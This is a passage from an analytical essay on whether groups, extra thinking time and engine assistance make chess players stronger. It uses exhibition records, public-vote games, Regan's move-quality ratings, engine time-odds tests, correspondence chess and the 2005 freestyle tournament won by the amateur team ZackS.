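Capablanca scored 79 per cent in the 186 games of his three exhibitions against groups, which corresponds to an advantage of about 230 Elo points. Wall counts 491 exhibitions in his career, with 13,545 games and a score of 92 per cent, or about 420 points. Nearly all of those games must have been against single opponents. Taken at face value, the difference means that consulting in groups of four or five raised the opponents' strength by about 190 points.

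A comparison within New York gives a larger figure. In November 1926, according to Winter, Capablanca played 25 members of the Marshall Chess Club, one at each board, winning 22 games and drawing 3. He scored 94 per cent, equivalent to an advantage of about 480 points, compared with 164 points when he met the groups just over four years later. This suggests that consulting was worth more than 300 points. But 25 games is a very small sample, and if Capablanca had lost two of the games he won, the estimate would drop to about 150.

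Other comparisons make the gain disappear. These are some of Capablanca's results against people playing alone:

| Exhibition or tour | Games | Capablanca's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, 1922 | 103 | 99.5% |
| United States tour, 1909 | 602 | 96% |
| Mexico tour, 1933 | 464 | 96% |
| Marshall Chess Club, New York, 1926 | 25 | 94% |
| London, 1925 | 46 | 83% |
| Soviet tour, 1936 | 390 | 79% |
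| Leningrad, 1935 | 30 | 48% |
| Moscow, 1935 | 30 | 38% |

Winter gives the Cleveland result, and Wall gives the results of the three tours. *Simultaneous Chess* (1925), in the Poverty Bay Herald, describes the London opponents as "leading English chess exponents". The blogger ddtru mentions the two results from 1935 in *Smyslov and Moscow 1935 tournament* to show how strong young Soviet players already were.

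Single players on the Soviet tour of 1936 did as well against Capablanca as the groups in New York and Havana had done, and those in Leningrad and Moscow did far better than any of the groups. The strength of the opponents clearly affects these scores more than consulting does, and nobody measured it because the Elo system didn't exist yet. If the Soviet exhibitions were the baseline, consulting would appear useless or even harmful.

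Alekhine's blindfold exhibitions, in which he played without seeing the boards, show the same problem. In New York in 1924 he played 26 individuals and, according to LearningChess' *Chess Curiosities*, won 16 games, drew 5 and lost 5, a score of 71 per cent. In Paris a year later he played 28 teams of four and, according to *Re: Blindfold Chess - the book*, a post on the ChessTalk forum, won 22 games, drew 3 and lost 3, a score of 84 per cent. The teams therefore did worse than the individuals, by about 130 Elo points. Alekhine said his New York opponents were generally stronger. The Parisians disputed this, but Hearst (2009), in *Three by Alekhine, Two Excellent and One Perhaps His Worst*, sides with Alekhine after looking at the surviving games.

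Alekhine gave an ordinary exhibition in Connecticut at about the time of the New York armory event. The newspaper column reprinted by Fischer Newspaper Archives reports that he won 39 games, drew 1 and lost 2, a score of 94 per cent, compared with 74 per cent against the groups. In Los Angeles, five weeks after the armory event, he played 48 people over two evenings, winning 45 games and drawing 3, or 97 per cent. The opponents in both places may well have been weaker than the New York clubs and colleges, and 26 of the 48 in Los Angeles played at the Hollywood Chess Club, which was new.

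The records also contain mistakes. Winter warns that facts about such exhibitions are very hard to establish, and Wall found three different totals for Capablanca's 1909 tour, ranging from 602 games to 720. Capablanca's score is 96 or 97 per cent with any of these totals.

### Boards, minutes and attention

The number of boards seems to matter less than one might expect. Capablanca faced 103 people in Cleveland and conceded a single draw. In February 1915, he scored 83 per cent on 65 boards against 84 opponents, some playing alone and some consulting. With only 19 more people than boards, at least 46 boards had one player each. In Havana in 1932, he scored 82 per cent on 66 boards with five people at each. The extra people made no visible difference, though the two exhibitions were in different cities and 17 years apart.

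In 1915, Capablanca took about ten minutes to go round all the tables, according to a report quoted by Winter, so he spent roughly nine seconds on each move while his opponents had ten minutes to prepare theirs. Alekhine was faster at first in Paris, averaging three seconds a move, according to the Star (Christchurch)'s *Chess Prodigy's Prowess* (1932).

This divided attention affects both kinds of exhibition, so they can still be compared. But 164 points wasn't the real gap between Capablanca and the New York groups. He would presumably have won more often if he had played one group at a time and had longer to think.

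It also means the groups had little time to work together. Ten minutes is enough for four people to compare first impressions and follow a few lines, but not for the repeated rounds of analysis that a team can do in two days. The time shrinks as games finish, because the master comes back sooner. In 1915, when nine players were left, Capablanca was going round in two minutes. So the opponents who held out longest had the least time to discuss their moves, often in an endgame where one mistake could lose the game.

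### The best player at the table

Even if groups did play 190 points better than individuals, they might not have gained anything from one another's ideas. Suppose the ratings of the people in the hall have a standard deviation of 200 points, and the organisers seat them in groups at random. The strongest person in a group of four will be, on average, about 205 points better than the typical person in the hall, and the strongest in a group of five about 235 points better. If the others said nothing and let that person choose the moves, the groups would do as well as estimated.

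Clubs and schools entered their own teams, whose members were probably closer in strength than this, so the effect would have been smaller. But it was certainly present in one team that beat Capablanca in 1931, made up of Reuben Fine, D. MacMurray, E. Schwartz and L. W. Stephens. Fine was then 16, and seven years later he tied for first place in a tournament ahead of both Capablanca and Alekhine. He included the team's game in a book of his own best games. One of Winter's correspondents asked whether Fine had won it himself or the group had worked together throughout, and Winter's page doesn't settle the question.

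The exhibitions are therefore compatible with a gain of about 200 points over a group's average member and no gain over its best member. The teams of identical engine copies gained only 60 or 65 points by voting, but none of that gain could have come from following the strongest member, because the copies were equally strong. To test whether groups of people outperform their strongest member, organisers could ask the same players to face the master alone one week and in groups the next, then compare each group's results with those of its strongest member.

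### One master against one group

A master who plays a single group can give it full attention. The most famous game of this kind took place at the Paris Opera in 1858, during a performance. Paul Morphy, a 21-year-old American and the strongest player of his day, faced the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard. The two consulted with each other and lost in 17 moves.

The two noblemen made the decisive mistake on the ninth move, when they advanced a pawn to drive away Morphy's bishop. Morphy took the pawn with a knight, giving up the knight for two pawns and an attack on their uncastled king. He later gave up a rook for a knight, and then sacrificed his queen. The noblemen's only legal move was to take the queen, and Morphy then mated with his rook, supported by his last bishop. They still had a queen, a rook, a bishop and a knight, but the rook and bishop had never moved.

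*Edward Winter's Chess Explorations (46)* cites both a writer who voted this the best game ever played and the English grandmaster John Nunn, who calls it "not an especially good game" because the sides were so unequal. Nunn's point is the relevant one for judging the value of consultation, because two people who are both unfamiliar with an attack can discuss the position at length without seeing it coming.

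Groups did just as badly in a larger collection of games. The website chessgames.com has a page for *Allies*, its name for unidentified people consulting together, with 82 games played between 1837 and 1946. Excluding exhibitions, games at odds and the like, the allies won 3, drew 3 and lost 51, a score of 8 per cent. The groups in the New York armory scored 28 per cent against Capablanca. A master facing one group can think about a move for minutes instead of seconds, which may explain part of the difference.

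But these 57 games are a poor sample. Nobody set out to record every consultation game, and editors may have preferred to print a famous player's elegant wins. One user of the site suggested the opposite bias, that only a master's losses in exhibitions get published. Unidentified players are also likely to be weaker than identified ones, such as the Duke and the Count, whose games the site files under their own names. The masters didn't always win. In 1857 Howard Staunton, England's leading player in the 1840s, played four games against allies, winning two, drawing one and losing one.

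Wall credits Capablanca with 21 wins, 9 draws and no losses in consultation games, a score of 85 per cent. In some consultation games the master also had a partner, so this figure can't be used to measure how one player does against many.

### Public votes

In games played by public vote, the voters can't see one another, and most never communicate. When Anatoly Karpov, then the FIDE world champion, played an online game against the public in 1996, voters had about ten minutes for each move, with no official coaches and no forum. Karpov won in 32 moves. This was close to a pure test of voting without discussion, though a very small one, since it was a single game.

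The World Team of 1999 had days for each move, coaches and an analysis tree, and still had a drawn position after fifty moves. From 2006, members of chessgames.com formed their own World Team, which also spent days on each move, posted its analysis on the site and could use engines. Its opponents included correspondence grandmasters, who specialise in games played over months. The team beat the German Arno Nickel and the Dutchman Gert Jan Timmerman, a former correspondence world champion, but lost to another former champion, Mikhail Umansky.

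These results are better than any other public team's, but they are evidence on a different question. Correspondence players may consult engines too, so neither side had a machine that the other lacked. The team did have more people to run the engines, choose which lines to examine and argue about the results, and its wins against two such specialists suggest that this extra work helped. They don't show that the team could have beaten Kasparov, because a correspondence title measures play with days to think and an engine to consult, and its holder may be much weaker than a world champion at the board.

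In September and October 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand played nearly 70,000 people on Chess.com, which forbids engine help. The game lasted 24 moves and at most 61 days. The two sides therefore averaged no more than about 31 hours a move, and the voters weren't short of time.

In *End of The World*, the English grandmaster McShane (2024) considers the game good evidence that the wisdom of crowds "does not reliably select good chess moves". He blames the World's 14th move, 14...Qxd5. Its appeal was easy to see, since the queen captured a pawn, defended another and attacked a third. But it also left the king short of defenders, and Anand's reply, 15.Qh5, began an attack that the World never stopped. The World took one more pawn, Anand sacrificed a rook to draw the king into the open, and he gave mate five moves later. McShane thinks either 14...Qg5 or 14...f5 would have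 been better.

This is the tempting mistake from the theory of voting. When one wrong move has three visible attractions, wrong votes concentrate on it, and another 70,000 voters would only have made the result more certain. The team needed somebody to point out 15.Qh5, which was only one move away, and a way for the other voters to notice. In 1999 a refutation like that would probably have gone into Krush's tree within hours.

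In April and May 2025 Magnus Carlsen played more than 143,000 people on the same site, with 24 hours for each move. The pieces began on shuffled squares, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The World drew after 32 moves by giving check until the position had occurred three times. Carlsen said the team had played very sound chess throughout, though not the most enterprising moves, and that staying close to normal chess had worked well for it.

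### Organisation, engines and quiet positions

Team size does little to explain these results. The largest team drew, but the second largest lost in 24 moves, and the team that won games was far smaller than either.

Organised analysis is a better explanation of the results. Two teams shared detailed analysis: the 1999 team held out for fifty moves against Kasparov, and the chessgames.com team beat two correspondence grandmasters. Karpov's opponents couldn't share analysis and lost quickly. Anand's opponents could have shared it, but neither their game nor Carlsen's, both played on Chess.com, seems to have produced anything like Krush's tree. Carlsen's opponents are the exception, because they drew without one.

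The effect of engines is harder to isolate. The most successful team was allowed to use them, but it was also well organised, and its opponents' preparations were too. Even where engines were banned, voters may have used them. On a site with 143,000 participants, anybody could check a position privately on a phone, and a small minority doing so could have a large influence. If 95 per cent of voters are honest and split evenly between two moves, and the other 5 per cent all vote for whichever of the two an engine prefers, the engine's move wins by 52.5 per cent to 47.5. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Carlsen game, and the World's 14th move against Anand suggests that engine users had little influence on that vote.

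The last possible explanation is the kind of position. McShane calls Anand's choice of opening "particularly astute" because it led to a murky position in which the World had plenty of chances to go wrong. Carlsen said that his opponents kept the game normal. These accounts seem to conflict with the prediction that teams gain most in tactical positions, where calculation can settle an argument, but that prediction assumes that team members show one another their calculations. A crowd that only votes doesn't get this benefit, so it has good reason to avoid positions in which the natural move loses to an attack.

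Quiet positions also make it easier to hold a stronger player to a draw, whether or not the team understands them better. But a position with few pieces isn't necessarily safe, as the 1999 team found in its queen ending.

Chance alone could explain why the two games on Chess.com ended differently. A team 300 Elo points weaker than a champion would draw about 30 per cent of its games if it never won any. If it played two games in the same way, it would lose one and draw the other 42 per cent of the time.

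## What extra thinking time is worth

The exhibitions and public votes can't show what thinking time is worth by itself, because they changed the number of players too. Its value is easier to judge from individuals who play without help at different speeds. In classical chess, the usual form for serious tournaments, each player typically has two and a half hours for the first 60 moves. Rapid chess often allows about 25 minutes for the same number of moves, and blitz about five minutes.

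### Classical, rapid and blitz

Ken Regan, who worked on the World Team's queen ending, is also a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. He rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, explains the method:

1. A strong engine evaluates every legal move in each position.
2. A formula turns these evaluations into the probability that a player of a given skill would choose each move.
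3. Regan adjusts the skill settings until the formula fits the player's games, both in how often the player chose the engine's favourite move and in how much the other moves lost.
4. He converts the settings to an Elo rating, using classical games between players of known strength.

In simplified form, the formula is

p = (p_best)^k

where p_best is the probability of the best move, and k is 1 for a move that is just as good and larger for a worse one. If the best move has a probability of 50 per cent, a slightly worse move with k = 3 has 12.5 per cent, and a serious mistake with k = 10 has about 0.1 per cent. The stronger the player, the faster k rises as moves get worse.

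Regan found that players' moves were 240 points worse in rapid games than in classical ones, and 575 points worse in blitz, each give or take about 25 points.

| Format | Minutes for 60 moves | Quality compared with classical | Gain per doubling of time, from the next faster format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 5 | −575 | |
| Rapid | 25 | −240 | 144 |
| Classical | 150 | 0 | 93 |

The last column is calculated from the others. For example, going from 25 minutes to 150 is about 2.6 doublings, and 240 points divided by 2.6 is about 93 points per doubling. Each doubling therefore adds fewer points for people who already have more time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (Regan, 2018) discusses an estimate by another international master, Greg Shahade, that cutting classical time by 25 to 30 per cent would lower playing strength by only about 30 points. That works out at roughly 65 points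 per doubling, and Regan thought it was about right.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than 25 points. In 2018, Regan gave a preliminary figure of 280 to 290 points for the World Rapid championships, which use the same time limit as the rapid games in the table.

Comparing quick and slow moves within the same game is a misleading way to measure the value of thinking time, because players answer easy positions quickly and spend their time on hard ones. At a seniors' team championship in 2024, players rated 2000 to 2200 performed at 3235 on moves that took them ten seconds or less, and at 1235 on moves that took them 10 to 15 minutes. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) separates positions by how many reasonable choices they offered. The players spent 56 seconds on average and performed at 2645 when there were few such choices, but spent more than four minutes and performed at 2000 when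 there were many.

Regan notes that this pattern reproduces a result from Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), who measured a position's complexity by how much work an engine needed to analyse it to a fixed depth. The harm from having too little time shows in the results only when players have almost run out. With three minutes or less on the clock, the seniors performed at a rating of about 1540, compared with 2175 overall.

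### Kasparov with his time divided

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examines how having less time affects a player much stronger than his opponents. Kasparov played several matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong players at once with a clock on every board. Against six opponents, he had about a sixth of his usual time for each move. Gobet and Simon concluded that he played only slightly below his normal strength.

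They took this as evidence that grandmasters depend mainly on recognising familiar patterns, which takes seconds, and less on calculating ahead. If so, extra hours would give limited help to a weaker player, who can't learn thousands of patterns between moves.

The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed this in 2003, objecting that Gobet and Simon hadn't reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet's reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, supplied the figures. With four more matches included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. His official rating rose from about 2700 to over 2800 during those years, so the loss was roughly 100 points. Each match had only a handful of games, so luck alone could produce much of the variation.

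Chabris and Hearst also did their own analysis of a yearly tournament in Monaco where leading grandmasters played rapid games. They used an engine to count blunders, which they defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. The grandmasters made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in their classical games against each other. Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial difference. Gobet replied that the players had less than a sixth of their usual time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders. He added that nobody could tell whether this was a large increase without knowing how often weaker players blundered.

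Regan's work can be used to answer that question because he measured games from the same series of tournaments. He found a drop of 200 to 210 points, which is hard to call slight. His method includes the small errors that decide most games between top players, which Gobet himself had argued that blunder counts miss.

Kasparov apparently lost only half as much, but his figure comes from results, which are noisier than move quality. He may also have been unusually good at fast chess, as Magnus Carlsen is. In the three rapid games that decided the 2018 world championship, Regan measured Carlsen at 2945, well above his classical rating, while his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, fell to 2575. Three games is a tiny sample, though, and Carlsen's figure has a margin of error of 190 points. A reader suggested that Caruana's weaker play had made Carlsen's job easier, and Regan agreed that this could inflate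 the figure.

### Doubling an engine's time

With engines, a tester can change the thinking time and keep everything else the same. *time odds matches* reports games between copies of one engine with different amounts of time. These are the rating points gained from each doubling:

| Increase in time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 37 | 55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 35 | 47 |
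| 4 to 8 seconds | 15 | 44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 34 |

Each version played between 1,000 and 2,750 games, so the dip in the middle of the Stockfish column may be due to chance. Other sources report a similar general decline. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine rated 1658 when it played its neural network's first choice without searching, and 3251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. In the forum discussion *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), Uri Blass wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points but now adds almost nothing for the top engines.

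A participant in *Doubling of time control*, an earlier discussion of a 3,000-game test, argued that extra time still improves the engines' moves. He said an engine with an hour to think finds much better moves than one with a second, but more games are drawn when both sides play carefully, and the draws hide the improvement. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos estimated that the engine Komodo would gain nothing from more time once its rating reached 3700 to 3800, because it would draw every game against itself. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about how ratings, draws and time are related.

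The same decline appears in a game with few draws, so draws can't be the whole explanation. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. The researchers doubled the program's time six times, from a sixteenth of a second per move to four seconds, and played 10,000 games at each step. The version with more time scored 56.4, 56.5, 56.7, 54.0, 53.7 and 52.3 per cent, equivalent to gains of about 45, 45, 47, 28, 26 and 16 rating points. Over the last four steps the gain fell by two thirds, while the share of draws stayed at about 15 per cent.

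Komodo's results suggest that the weaker side needs 32 times as much thinking time to make up a 200-point gap. Starting from one second, Komodo's first four doublings of thinking time add 55, 47, 44 and 34 points, for a total of 180. Each gain is about 85 per cent of the one before, so a fifth doubling would add about 29 points and bring the total to 209.

The answer is very different for a Komodo that already has 16 seconds. Its next doubling adds 29 points, the one after that about 25, and so on. The total gain from any number of further doublings can never exceed

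28.9 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 193 points

so on this assumption no amount of time would be enough.

Applying these numbers to people would be a mistake. At the rate Regan found between rapid and classical chess, a human would need only a little over two doublings of thinking time to gain 200 points, or about 11 hours for 60 moves. But the World Team had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move, and at the same rate, that much time would add more than 800 points. A good club player would then be as strong as a world champion, which is hard to believe. People tire, forget lines they have already examined and examine them again. Regan's figures also stop at normal tournament speeds, so they don't show how quickly the gains shrink beyond that.

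The comparison has a more basic problem. The two Komodos have the same knowledge and differ only in time, whereas a club player and a grandmaster with equal time differ in what they know. Extra time can completely close the gap between the Komodos, but it may not make up for what the club player doesn't know.

### Correspondence chess

Long before there were computers, chess players competed by post, with days for each move. They could consult books and move the pieces on a board while they analysed. Even the best of these players didn't draw nearly all their games with each other, as they would have if days of analysis had been enough to eliminate serious mistakes. Hans Berliner, an American who never became a grandmaster in ordinary chess, won the world correspondence championship that ended in 1968 with 12 wins and 4 draws. His score of 88 per cent corresponds to an advantage of nearly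 340 rating points over the other finalists, who had as much time as he did. Some people evidently use long hours better than others, whether through patience, organisation or willingness to distrust their first impressions.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation now allows engines, and wins have almost disappeared from its highest level. In the 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, the 17 players drew 126 of their 136 games (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten games counted as wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and share the title.

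The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. By August 2026 the players had finished 54 per cent of their games, all draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The unfinished games could still produce a winner, since players may agree to a draw early but have to play on to win.

Whether the human still contributes anything is disputed. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, said in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) that a player who just copies the engine can get a fairly good rating but won't reach the top. He sorted the candidate moves by piece, played out the engine's plans to see where they led, went back to look for alternatives and made the engine examine ideas it had passed over. He didn't always choose the move it rated highest. He was using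 a computer from 2008, which suggests that his results didn't depend on powerful hardware.

Other successful players agreed. In 2016 a mailing list contributor who signed as Tim cited an interview with the world correspondence champion Leonardo Ljubičić as evidence that people still had something to add. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship in 2022, credited a win in a blocked position to a plan of about thirty moves that forced his opponent to advance a pawn. An engine could not be expected to look that far ahead.

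Sceptics reply that a move is probably bad if a player much stronger than any human rejects it. Some readers of Morrow's interview argued that chess skill hardly matters any more. One pointed out that a leading player in this kind of chess had been rated only about 1600, and asked when anybody had last won a game at the top level.

Morrow and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. Most of what he describes is careful research, which a patient person could do without being a strong player. But he was too confident in human knowledge in at least one case. He doubted that engines like Leela, then a new project, could catch up with what correspondence players had learned, but Leela has since become one of the strongest engines in the world.

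A fair test of what a champion adds to the engine would enter the champion in the same tournaments as a novice who has the same computer and always plays the engine's first choice. Nobody seems to have done this. It would show little in a world final today, because if everyone draws, the two will finish level whatever the champion adds.

Human effort was easier to detect in the 2000s, when Arno Nickel could still beat the chess machine Hydra at correspondence speed. Morrow was on the chessgames.com team that beat Gert Jan Timmerman in a game begun in 2007. He recalled that about 20 people did the work, each using engines to investigate different lines. They couldn't find a forced win, so they kept choosing the moves hardest for one man to solve, and Timmerman eventually missed the line that would have drawn.

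### Fewer blunders or better understanding

Extra time prevents blunders, but for grandmasters this seems to be the smaller part of its value. In the Monaco games, they made 1.83 more blunders per 1,000 moves than in classical chess. At 40 moves per game, that is about one extra blunder every 14 games. Even if each one turned a win into a loss, a player would lose only 0.07 points per game. A player who becomes 200 rating points weaker loses about 0.26 points per game against a former equal. On these figures, blunders explain at most a little over a quarter of the drop that Regan measured. The engine that counted the blunders was weaker than today's and probably missed some, but it would have had to miss most of them for blunders to explain the whole drop.

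The rest must come from smaller improvements spread over many moves. Regan's ratings depend partly on how often a player picks the engine's top move, so they suggest that people with more time choose more of the moves a much stronger player would. Extra time therefore probably helps a weaker player anticipate a stronger one's moves as well as avoid blunders. Club players blunder far more often than grandmasters, so preventing blunders may be worth more to them.

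There are limits to how much extra time can help a weaker player. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players think. According to Gobet, he found that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, or seven and a half doublings. This supports the view that a grandmaster's advantage lies in recognising what matters, though calculation plays a part too. Campitelli and Gobet found that in complex positions stronger players looked further ahead and searched faster. An amateur with more time could make up for slower searching, but only after finding the right moves to search.

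The engine whose rating rose from 1658 to 3251 gives a rough measure of how far time can replace judgement. Its developers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the original. With 10,000 searches per move, the smaller network was rated 2697 and the original 3114. Giving the smaller one ten times as many searches raised it to 2873, which made up 176 of the 417 points between them. The result may not hold for people, and nobody seems to have tried the equivalent experiment, which would be to ask club players to predict a grandmaster's next move after a minute of thought and again after a day.

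## Results of players aided by engines

An engine can give a player strong moves they would not have found with any amount of extra time. People make two claims about such players that are easy to confuse: that engines narrow the gap between a weaker human and a stronger one, and that a human with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

### The León matches

Advanced chess began in León, Spain, in June 1998, when Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. According to Crowther (1998), in *The Week in Chess 188*, Kasparov was rated 2825 and Topalov 2740. Each had one hour per game and an identical computer with the engine Fritz 5 and a large database of past games. Each won two games and they drew the other two, so the match ended 3–3. Kasparov then won a play-off of very fast games played without computers.

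About a month earlier, in Sofia, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without engines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained the difference by saying that the machine had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics.

The Sofia games partly support him. The Independent's *Games* describes the third, in which Topalov was a piece ahead but had very little time left. A quiet pawn move would have won, but he took a pawn with his rook, which allowed a forced mate. Any engine would have warned him. An engine would have helped Kasparov too. Hartston's *Chess* (1998) reports that in the first game Kasparov missed a winning combination and Topalov then missed the best defence. Kasparov had also picked an opening that he and Karpov had explored in 1984, because Topalov was nine at the time and wouldn't remember it, but in León Topalov could have looked it up.

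Six games are too few to show how much the engines mattered. By the Elo formula, a lead of 85 points gives an expected score of 62 per cent, or 3.7 points out of six. If 40 per cent of games are drawn, a player with that lead fails to win a six-game match about 30 per cent of the time, even without engines. The result in Sofia was more unusual, since the same player would win four games in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Even if the engines had made no difference, Kasparov would probably have done worse in León than in Sofia.

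Crowther thought that Kasparov used his computer too much in León, which left him short of time in the first game and was probably why he lost the fifth instead of drawing it. Topalov agreed to repeat moves in the last game although he had the better position, and admitted afterwards that he should have played on.

In 1999 the world's number two, Viswanathan Anand, beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in León, using the engine Hiarcs, according to The Independent. Both men had engines, but Anand was much better at using them. Rediff's *Anand proves too good* (1999) reports that Karpov learned the more advanced features of the database program only hours before the third game. Both players found the same old game of Karpov's in the database, which took Anand a few minutes and Karpov more than half his hour. Karpov had no time to consult his engine when he came under attack. So giving both players the same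 help can widen a gap if one uses it better, although nobody knows what the score would have been without computers.

Anand won again in 2000 and 2001, when the event was a knockout for four players. Sportstar's *A likable champion* (2001) reports that he beat Alexei Shirov in both finals, by 1.5–0.5 and then 2.5–1.5. In 2001 the players had 20 minutes each, plus 15 seconds a move, and consulted their engines for at most 40 seconds. Anand tried running two engines at once, found it "too much information to process", and went back to one.

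Vladimir Kramnik ended Anand's run in 2002 by winning one game and drawing five. In ChessBase's *Kramnik on Advanced Chess and Fritz* (2002), he said he was surprised that they hadn't drawn all six. He believed that computers reduced the difference in strength between players. He said he could normally beat an opponent rated 2600 without great difficulty, but that it was much harder when both had an engine. The best players understand chess better and calculate better than their rivals, he said, but calculating better is less of an advantage when everyone has a machine.

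None of these matches gave an engine to only one player, which would most directly test a weaker side against an unaided champion. Kramnik was sure that the player with the engine would win games of an hour or less. Kasparov's results make this plausible even for amateurs. In 2003, he tied two matches against programs running on computers that anyone could buy, so a beginner who copied either program's moves would have tied with him too.

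### Anything goes

The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 let amateurs with engines play against grandmasters who also had engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for the tournaments, and ChessBase ran them on its website, Playchess. Players could enter alone or as a team, and could consult engines, books, friends or grandmasters. Engines could also enter without human help. Most events gave each player an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

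The first tournament began in May 2005 with a qualifier of 48 entrants. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the top eleven joined titled players and leading computer teams in an eight-round main event with 43 entrants, and the best eight went on to a knockout of four-game matches. The first prize was $10,000.

Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine that many people expected to win, entered twice and missed the quarter-finals both times. A 16-processor version playing alone scored 3.5 out of 8, and a 32-processor version with some human help scored 4, although the larger machine was running new software that its team hadn't fully tested. Hydra was therefore only average among players with engines, but ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports that later that month it beat Michael Adams, the world's number seven, 5.5–0.5 when he played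 without an engine.

One engine, entered as "Dieb Fritz" and running on a four-processor server, reached the quarter-finals without human help. It lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives one of their games, in which the engine's pawns got stuck on dark squares and blocked its own bishop. More than twenty moves later, it lost the ending because of that bishop. Engines in 2005 couldn't plan that far ahead, so a human could still improve on their play.

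Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. ChessBase concluded from this that a titled player with a computer was generally much stronger than a computer alone, even one with vastly better hardware. But as many as 32 of the 43 entrants had joined the main event as titled players or leading computer teams, so the proportion of titled players may have been no higher in the quarter-finals than among the entrants.

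### ZackS

The winning entry, "ZackS", was a team of two untitled friends from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old school sports coach, was rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator, was rated just under 1400. They came first in both the qualifier, with 6 out of 7, and the main event, with 6.5 out of 8. They then won three knockout matches, including one against Kosyrev, rated 2542. In the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated over 2600 by 2.5–1.5.

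If American and international ratings are roughly comparable, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1685 an expected score of less than 1 per cent against Kosyrev. That disadvantage disappeared when both sides used engines.

Cramton and Stephen explained their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary home computers, one of them borrowed from Cramton's father, with less than 1.3 gigabytes of memory between them. Each usually ran a different engine: Shredder 8, Fritz 8 or Junior 7. For a typical move, they worked like this:

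1. They chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on.
2. They divided the candidates, and each of them investigated different lines.
3. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' opinions, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.

The two players had no fixed rule for choosing between engines that disagreed. They relied on knowing how each program evaluated different kinds of position. Stephen said he had played more than 10,000 games with engines on Playchess. The two also tried to see past each engine's horizon, the point where its search stops.

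They sometimes overruled all their engines. In the game that decided the final, nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move, 23.h3. They played 23.Qe3 instead, because Dobrov would then have to put his queen on a worse square before he could advance his centre pawns. He did move his queen, and they won 35 moves later.

This method didn't always work. In the quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, an international master with a computer, they couldn't agree on what was happening in the second game and were probably losing. In the third they had a promising position, argued about how to continue and chose badly. They survived by winning the fourth.

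### What ZackS and the spectators foresaw

Stephen recorded a few predictions in his notes on the deciding game, and most were wrong. Before the match, he and Cramton had concluded from a database of Dobrov's games that Dobrov wouldn't play the Najdorf, an opening for Black, but he played it in the first and third games. At move 18 their engines suggested several replies for Dobrov, but he played something else. They then expected 19...Bb5, one of the top choices of both Fritz and Shredder, but Dobrov played 19...e5.

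The team's best prediction was 7...b5, a reply it had helped to bring about. It had prepared for that move, so it chose a common seventh move, hoping Dobrov would reply from habit. He did, and for about ten moves he had to work out for himself a position the team had already studied. The team won even though it predicted his moves poorly overall, just as players can score well in ordinary chess without much foresight.

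Spectators with engines also had trouble predicting ZackS. In a game against Blauert, everyone watching on Playchess expected 30.Re1 because their engines chose it. ZackS instead played 30.Rg5, a better way to continue the attack, and moved the rook to e1 three moves later.

### Was it the process?

Kasparov concluded from ZackS's victory that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He thought the two amateurs had won because they were skilled at coaching their computers to look deeply into positions.

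Better hardware probably doesn't explain their success, because Hydra had far more computing power and finished well behind them. But having three machines let two people investigate different moves at the same time, which a grandmaster with one laptop couldn't do.

Opening preparation is a more serious alternative explanation for Cramton and Stephen's success. In the deciding game, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, including a pawn advance at move 16 that he had found in a recent correspondence game. By then they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds. Their trouble against Blauert also suggests that preparation mattered, since they had expected a different opponent and learned they would face him only minutes before the match began. Preparation could be considered part of a good process, but it is different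 from making better decisions during the game, and a grandmaster could match it by buying the same engines and spending as much time with them.

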